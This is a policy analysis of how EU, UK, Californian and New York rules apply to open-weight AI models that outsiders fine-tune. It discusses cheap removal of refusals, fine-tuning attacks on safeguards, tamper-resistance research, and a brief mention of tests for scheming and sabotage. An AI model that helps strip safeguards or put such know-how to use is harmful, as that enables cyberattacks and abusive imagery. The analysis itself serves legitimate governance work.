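The EU's code is voluntary (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), but companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The chapter has no single rule on modification by outsiders, but many of its provisions are relevant to such modification.

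| Provision | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Consider its release strategy and the model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk |
| Appendix 3.2 | Bring out the model's full abilities in tests, for example by fine-tuning it, with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, as far as its decision depends on those safeguards |
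| Measure 4.1 | Leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for safeguards that people get around |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable |
| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how it will distribute the model |
| Measure 7.2 | Tell the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and what could foreseeably change that |
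| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model's abilities and effects after release |
| Measure 7.6 | Update its report if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold |
| Measure 9.1 | Look for serious incidents and make it easier for modifiers and others to report them |

These provisions are hardest to satisfy with open weights. The developer of a closed model can rely partly on refusals and on filters that check each request, because users cannot simply switch them off. A developer that plans to publish the weights and finds that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals can hardly call those refusals robust under Measure 5.1. It then has to show that the risks would be acceptable without the refusals, or keep the weights private. Measure 5.1 suggests withholding the weights at first as one safeguard.

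How much fine-tuning the developer must do depends on whom it expects to misuse the model. Samwald and colleagues give figures for attackers who might steal the weights. They treat outside attackers who do not work for a government as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The chapter gives no similar figures for people who misuse a published model, so a developer that expects lone amateurs could do far less fine-tuning than one that expects a well-funded group.

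Developers also have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Developers use different methods and baselines, so their results are hard to compare.

Independent evaluators provide some check. Appendix 3.5 normally requires a signatory to bring them in, and Appendix 3.4 entitles them to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, if one exists. They should also have enough time, which for most tests means about 20 business days. The signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already found safe, or if the signatory searches early and finds no qualified evaluators.

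Many developers of open-weight models have not signed. In September 2026 the European Commission listed OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs as signatories, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Meta has refused to sign, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Developers that have not signed still have the Act's duties if their models pose systemic risk and are on the EU market, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way. The AI Office has begun to check compliance, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

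### After the weights are public

Under Commitment 6 of the code, a signatory must protect a model's weights against theft only until it publishes them. The duties to monitor the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents continue after publication.

Monitoring an open model means looking for public traces of its use. Measure 3.5 suggests watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, and collecting reports of people breaking the model's terms of use. If the developer learns that its model contributed, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, it normally has five days to report this under Measure 9.3, or two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the developer may never find out that an attacker used a private copy.

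Suppose outsiders fine-tune a model into a much better hacking tool than the original developer had predicted from its own tests, and the developer finds out. Measure 7.6 gives further training as an example of a change that can require a new report, and it does not limit this to training by the developer. The developer would then have to reassess the risks. If it found them unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would require it to act, for example by withdrawing or recalling the model.

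A recall would achieve little by then. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what, but nobody can recall a published file. A recall or a Commission restriction on the model's availability can stop official downloads, but the copies that people already have will keep working. The new assessment would be more useful for deciding whether to publish the next model.

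Safeguards on a developer's own servers do not apply to downloaded copies of a model. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 for download on 27 July 2026, and the news site Forkast pointed out that people who run the model themselves bypass the safeguards on Moonshot's hosted service.

Licences last longer than server-side safeguards, but they restrain only people who choose to obey them or whom the developer can find and sue. A developer can forbid cyberattacks in its licence without losing the EU's open-source exemption. The licence also needs to require modified versions to carry the same restrictions, because otherwise a modifier can usually release its version under different terms. The European Commission allows this requirement. A licence could restrain a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to stop a pseudonymous user who is already planning a crime.

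### California and New York

California's rules on modified versions apply to those the developer itself releases. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If someone else posts a modified version, the original developer has no new report to publish because it has not deployed anything.

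The law does not define "substantially modified". Large frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report, so each can set its own threshold. Smaller frontier developers do not have to explain this.

The developer's duties at the original release are broader. The California Legislature defined deploying a model to include making it available to others for modification, so publishing the weights counts. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks, including "foreseeable and material" ones from deployment, so a developer that publishes weights should probably consider foreseeable modifications. This too is an inference, since the Legislature did not mention modification by outsiders in the assessment requirement.

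The law does not explicitly require fine-tuning tests, but a large developer must comply with its own framework, so it must carry out any such tests it promises there. The law also does not forbid a developer from releasing a model whose risks it considers too high, whereas Measure 4.2 of the EU's code forbids this for companies that sign the code.

A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the law also leaves unclear whether a model that someone else has derived from one of them still counts as one of "its" models. Reportable incidents include unauthorized modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but that would rarely apply to open weights, because the developer has usually given everyone permission to modify them.

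New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but somewhat stricter. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### A chain in which nobody has to check

Suppose a company trains a model on 21 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Training takes 6 × 40 billion × 21 trillion, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company publishes the weights in the EU and the United States under a free and open-source licence. Someone else then fine-tunes the model for cyberattack on 200 million tokens and posts the result.

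The fine-tuning takes 6 × 40 billion × 200 million, or 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. This would take a single H100 chip about 27 hours and cost roughly $54. The modifier would have to use about 35,000 times as much compute to reach the Commission's one-third threshold.

| Duty | Original developer | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | No, below 10^25 FLOP | No, not a provider |
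| EU: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No, below 10^25 FLOP | No, not a provider |
| EU: report serious incidents | No, below 10^25 FLOP | No, not a provider |
| EU: protect the model against theft | No, below 10^25 FLOP | No, not a provider |
| EU: prepare technical documentation, including test results | No, open-source exemption | No, not a provider |
| EU: inform companies that build on the model | No, open-source exemption | No, not a provider |
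| EU: appoint a representative, if based outside the EU | No, open-source exemption | No, not a provider |
| EU: adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary | Yes | No, not a provider |
| California and New York: publish a transparency report | No, 5% of the threshold | No, 5% of the threshold |
| California and New York: publish a safety framework | No, 5% of the threshold | No, 5% of the threshold |
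| California and New York: report critical safety incidents | No, 5% of the threshold | No, 5% of the threshold |

The only duties here concern copyright and training data. Nobody has to find out whether the original model could help with a cyberattack, how much the fine-tuning improved that ability, or whether anyone has used the model to cause harm.

If the company had trained the same model on 42 trillion tokens, the training compute would have been just above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then presume that the model posed systemic risk, and the company would have to assess and reduce that risk before release. The modifier would still have no duties under these rules.

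A model below 10^25 FLOP can still be a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced ones or if the Commission designates it. But its developer does not have to notify the Commission, and the modifier might already have a copy by the time anyone notices that the model qualifies.

### What developers do before open releases

Some developers test for misuse without a clear legal duty to. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the company still tested it before release by fine-tuning it for biology and cyberattacks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. Users have since made hundreds of versions with the refusals removed.

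In 2026 the American company Thinking Machines followed a similar approach with its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by three outside organisations. FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. The company did not treat the model's refusals as a lasting safeguard, because anyone can remove them from an open model. It also fine-tuned its own variants of the model to assess the risk.

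The outside testers did not find that Inkling would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models made possible. Where they judged its safeguards instead, they found them not meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. Both standards compare Inkling with other models, so they share the weakness of OpenAI's comparison with rival models. The EU's code is stricter on this point because, for cyberattack and weapons risks, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set measurable levels based on what a model can do.

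Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was another precaution, though it did not stop a user from removing the model's refusals within weeks.

Developers have no common standard to follow, so their safety practices vary widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and finds large differences both among developers and across jurisdictions. It proposes tiered release, in which a developer's risk assessment would determine how open a model could be.

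### Weights that resist harmful retraining

If developers could publish weights that resisted harmful retraining, they would not have to rely on modifiers' good behaviour. Filtering the training data is the most promising method so far, though probably not for preventing use in cyberattacks. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a researcher who co-wrote the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues called filtering "a pretty good way" of resisting harmful fine-tuning.

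Other researchers try to build the resistance into the weights, for example by attacking the model repeatedly during training so that it becomes harder to change later. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes doing this on a larger scale. A month earlier, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that simple attacks could defeat existing defences.

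Weak testing can make a defence look better than it is. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that evaluators often test a model only before anyone has tampered with it. To compare defences, it provides a common set of attacks, including several kinds of fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal representations. A defence that withstands one of these attacks may fail against another, and an attacker needs only one that works.

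A partial defence could still be worthwhile. One that raised the cost of removing refusals from $1,200 to $120,000 would stop most hobbyists but not a group with €1 million to spend. Whether it counted as "sufficiently robust" under Measure 5.1 would again depend on which attacker the developer had in mind. For now, a developer that publishes weights should assume that a determined modifier can undo its safeguards.

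### Would stricter duties discourage open release?

The main argument for putting duties on original developers is that they can act before the weights become public, when caution is still effective. They also know what data they used and have the staff and computers to run difficult tests. There are also far fewer of them than people who publish models without refusals.

Developers might stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for everything strangers did with them. Open models help researchers and small companies, and the EU exempts many open models from some paperwork partly for that reason. California's lawmakers also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A cautious developer might also exclude the EU from its release, though people elsewhere could still modify the model freely. It is plausible that legal responsibility would deter releases,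 but the effect is hard to measure because outsiders seldom learn about releases that companies decided against.

The strength of the objection depends on the duty. Making developers liable for every derivative would seriously deter them, since they cannot control what modifiers do. A duty to test before release is much lighter, though its cost depends on the test. Removing a model's refusals and measuring what it can do costs little compared with training it. A worst-case attempt to add new skills, with a seven-figure budget like the one OpenAI imagined for an attacker, could cost a large fraction of the original training and would be hard for a small company to afford. The EU's code makes some allowance by letting smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

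Lawmakers could limit the burden by requiring the cheap test for any capable open-weight model and the expensive test only if the first shows skills close to a dangerous level. Under that rule, the company in the example above would at least have had to measure its model's hacking ability before publishing it.

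## What rules reach the modifier directly, and which are proposed?

Some laws apply to a modifier because of what the modified model is for, regardless of how much compute the modification used. The clearest examples concern sexual imagery. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. The UK has created an offence of making or adapting a tool to produce child abuse images, but it was not yet in force in late July 2026. Neither law covers a model specialised for cyberattack or biology. General criminal law and the law of negligence can apply to the makers of such models, but someone would usually have to prove what the modifier intended or that the model caused harm.

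### The EU ban on sexual imagery

The European Commission did not include this ban in its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act. National governments and the European Parliament added it during negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images.

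The ban has three parts:

- Nobody may supply a system intended to produce such material.
- Nobody may supply a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has reasonable safeguards.
- Nobody who counts as a deployer, the Act's word for a professional user of a system, may use one for the purpose of producing it.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

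The ban applies regardless of how much compute the training used. A company breaks the first part of the ban if it trains an adapter for 15 minutes so that an image model undresses people in photographs, and then sells the result as an app. Adding safeguards would not make the app legal, because it is banned for its purpose.

The original developer's position depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. If an image model cannot produce such pictures until someone fine-tunes it, its developer can argue that the fine-tuning was significant. That argument is weaker if users only have to load a ready-made adapter, which may take a few clicks. The Commission may clarify this in its guidelines on the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

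Before lawmakers agreed on the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could restrict open-source AI more than intended. The organisation wanted to exempt systems whose makers used adequate safeguards and acted on reports of misuse. The final law partly follows this approach for systems made for purposes other than the banned one. If someone gets around the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the European Union gives open-source release as an example.

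### Someone who only uploads weights

The ban probably does not reach someone who posts only model weights. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that posting a model on a public site can count as placing a general-purpose model on the market. Placing a model on the market triggers the rules for model providers, not this ban.

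The ban can arguably be read more broadly. The law's explanatory text lists cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse among the possible safeguards, and developers apply both to models. Its mention of open-source releases also suggests that lawmakers were thinking about downloadable files. But the ban itself uses the term "AI system", the Act distinguishes systems from models throughout, and courts are usually reluctant to extend a rule that carries such large fines.

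The part of the ban that covers use also has a gap, because the Act does not count someone as a deployer if they use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist could therefore train an adapter at home, post it without an interface and make images for private use without breaking any part of the ban. National criminal law could still apply, and the EU expressly allows prosecution under it alongside the ban.

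### The UK offence

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is better suited to people who share only weights. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a weights file or an adapter should qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it is also guilty.

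Prosecutors must show that someone made or adapted the model for this use. A general image model that could be misused would not be enough, and neither would an uncensored one unless there was evidence of that purpose. Someone accused of possessing or supplying such a model has a defence if they prove they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but many of its offences still needed regulations to bring them into force, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*. In late July, the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective". The government plans to apply the offence in Scotland and Northern Ireland as well as England and Wales, according to its *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

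Section 99 creates a separate offence of making, adapting or supplying tools that create fake intimate images, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

The table compares the EU ban with section 72 for child abuse images.

| What someone does | EU ban | UK section 72, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Sells an app designed to make the images | Banned | Offence |
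| Fine-tunes a model to make them and posts only the weights | Probably not banned | Offence |
| Keeps a copy of that model without using it | Not banned | Offence, unless a defence applies |
| Unknowingly stores a user's copy, then removes it promptly on finding out | Probably not banned | No offence |

### Hacking tools and weapons

The AI Act's list of banned practices does not include cyberattack or biological weapons, and the frontier laws in California and New York do not make it an offence to adapt a model for either. Lawmakers could not easily copy the UK's approach to models adapted to make child abuse images. Those models have almost no legitimate use, but security companies need models that can find and exploit flaws. WhiteRabbitNeo's developers, for example, trained it for defenders.

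Existing laws on hacking tools consider the person's intention. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make or adapt a program or data intending that someone will use it for computer crime. Supplying it is an offence even without that intention if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it that way. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making or distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime, if the person intends that use.

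Both laws could in principle apply to the user who removed GLM-5.3's refusals and advertised the result for offensive cyber work. The advertisement would be useful evidence but might not be enough, because "offensive" work includes break-ins that clients pay for to test their own defences. A court would also have to accept that model weights are a program or data of the kind the law covers, which seems easier under the British wording than the European.

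Laws on biological weapons mainly cover pathogens, toxins and the means of delivering them, so a model is not a weapon under those laws. American law makes it a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a model specialized in biology counts as such information. Someone who posts a model publicly seldom knows what a particular recipient plans to do with it.

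### Negligence and product liability

Someone harmed by a derivative could also sue its maker. Williams and colleagues explain that tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongful harm, generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. They think modifiers may find some risks easier to foresee than original developers do, because a modification often concerns one field. The modifier and the original developer can agree by contract which of them pays for a claim.

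The person suing would have to prove that the modifier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If a hospital sued over a break-in, it would first have to find out which model the attacker had used. The modifier could then argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model, or that the attacker alone was responsible for the crime. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that the difficulty of proving causation may be one reason. Lawmakers could reduce this difficulty by requiring courts to presume that a developer is responsible unless it proves otherwise.

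Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. But the claimant still has to prove that a defect caused the damage, and a hacking model that works as advertised is not defective in the ordinary sense. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would exempt most hobbyists.

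### Three ways to regulate modifications

Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025, before the Commission proposed its one-third test. They focus on the EU and the UK, assume that governments will regulate original developers, and consider three ways to deal with modifications.

The first option is to regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against a dangerous derivative without depending on the original developer, and well-meaning modifiers would know what they have to do. Even a simple duty to register would help officials learn who is modifying which models. The duties should be in proportion to the change. For example, a modifier might only have to show that its model still fits the original developer's "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The drawbacks are that the rules would be costly for small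 companies and hard to enforce against so many people. There might also be too few experts to write and check all the safety cases.

Governments could instead require original developers to control the risks of modification. Developers could vet customers before allowing them to fine-tune, watch for hazardous training data, or block fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of compute, such as 10% of that used to train the original model. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. A regulator would also have no power over a modifier who got around them. Nervous developers could also go too far by banning modification altogether or storing customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring them.

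The third option is to clarify how tort law applies and publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. Guidance is quick to introduce and lets governments test rules before making them compulsory. Courts might also use it to decide what reasonable care means. But modifiers can ignore the guidance, and tort law develops slowly and applies only after someone is harmed.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining the three. Under their proposal, governments would publish guidance for both groups now and include modification risks in any rules for original developers. Governments would also monitor whether modified models cause harm, and regulate a small group of modifiers if the other measures prove insufficient, which the researchers think may eventually happen.

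### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

A good criterion for selecting modifiers would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. Williams and colleagues assess many possible criteria, and each has at least one serious weakness. The table lists some of these criteria.

| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or number of staff | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
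| Compute used for the modification | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards |
| Training data on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics | Targets hazardous fields | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
| Large improvement in test scores | Good guide to some risks | Known only after the modification |
| Compute used for the original model | May indicate how capable it is | Ignores what the modifier did |
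| Whether the original developer allows major changes | Easy to measure | Encourages developers to forbid them |

They therefore suggest combining several criteria. A modifier could have duties only if the original model was already regulated. It would then be covered if it intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. At first, heavy use might mean 10% of the compute threshold for regulating original models, which would be 10^24 FLOP under the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models.

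A modifier who met these conditions would have to register, explain the change and its purpose, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that measures were in place to control it. The modifier could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was safe even without its safeguards.

This approach would cover someone who removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model for $1,200, because the amount of compute would not matter. It would not cover a hacking specialist based on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, since the original model is below the threshold. Williams and colleagues accept this limit because they want the duties to support existing rules, not extend them to more models. Their approach relies partly on modifiers to judge their own risks, as does the combined test that Hacker and Holweg propose.

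### Lessons from medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Regulators in other industries already deal with companies that change someone else's product. A company that sells a generic medicine must show that the medicine is equivalent to the original. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer only has to notify the regulator of minor changes to an approved medicine, but it needs approval for major ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly require a modifier to show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

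Aviation also has rules for outside modifiers. A company that wants to fit new wing tips to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate and has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate. A similar rule for AI models would require testing the whole modified model, even if the modifier changed only a small part of it.

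Sellers of chemicals that could be used in explosives must report suspicious purchases and check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Food companies in the EU must record who supplied each product and which businesses they sold it to, so that officials can trace contamination in both directions.

These systems depend on conditions that open-weight models lack. Aircraft and medicines need approval before anyone can sell them, but the AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models. An aircraft is also hard to modify in secret, whereas anyone can copy and alter a weights file at home. Records like those kept for food seem the easiest to adapt. A modifier could state which model it started from and what it changed, which would help investigators after an incident if the modifier told the truth.

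### Objections to regulating modifiers

One objection to regulating modifiers directly is that there are too many to supervise. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Narrow criteria like those of Williams and colleagues would exempt most of them. Criminal offences based on purpose also avoid the problem, because the police need to investigate only suspected offenders.

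Neither approach does much about anonymous or foreign modifiers. Someone who publishes a hacking model under a pseudonym is unlikely to register it. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that regulators cannot verify whether open-source providers comply with the AI Act, and that developers outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for ignoring it. The UK offence applies abroad to British nationals and companies, but not to a foreigner who uploads a model from another country. Duties on original developers can help because they apply before the weights are public, but only if the developer is within a regulator's reach.

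Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to assess the risk. Williams and colleagues propose that original developers share information about their models' abilities and limits, recommend tests and label versions clearly. The EU's open-source exemption, however, removes the duty to inform companies that build on a model. Lack of knowledge is a weaker objection for people who remove safeguards on purpose, because they know what they have changed.

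The last objection is that new duties would burden harmless businesses. Under the proposal by Williams and colleagues, a retailer that fine-tunes a model for customer service would have no duties if it had no reason to suspect a problem. But then nobody would have to check whether the fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Requiring a short, standard test would catch some of these accidents at little cost.

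### What hosting sites could do

Hosting sites are best placed to deal with anonymous and foreign modifiers, because a site can remove a file without knowing who made it. UK law already relies on hosting sites to some extent. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a site that stores a user's image generator commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. The rule encourages sites to act on reports, but gives them little reason to search for such files themselves.

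The Next Web reported that AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, found "virtually no safeguards" against uploading or running tools for sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face Spaces, where users can run models in a web browser. It also reported that only 3% of the Spaces the group audited moderated their own output. A Space combines a model with an interface, so the EU ban could apply to whoever publishes one. But The Next Web pointed out that the underlying model stays online, and someone else can build another app on it.

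Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage hosting sites to adopt guidance for modifiers, but they leave the details to later research. A site could require uploaders to name the original model and describe their changes. It could also verify the identity of anyone who posts a model without refusals, and publish clear rules on which models it removes. Hugging Face took down one altered version of GLM-5.3 and left similar models up without explaining why.

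10a Labs counted about 338 new models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face each month, or roughly 11 a day, which a small team could probably review by hand. Uploaders could avoid review by leaving out the labels that identify these models, so Hugging Face would also need to run some tests itself. It would also have to act quickly, before copies spread.
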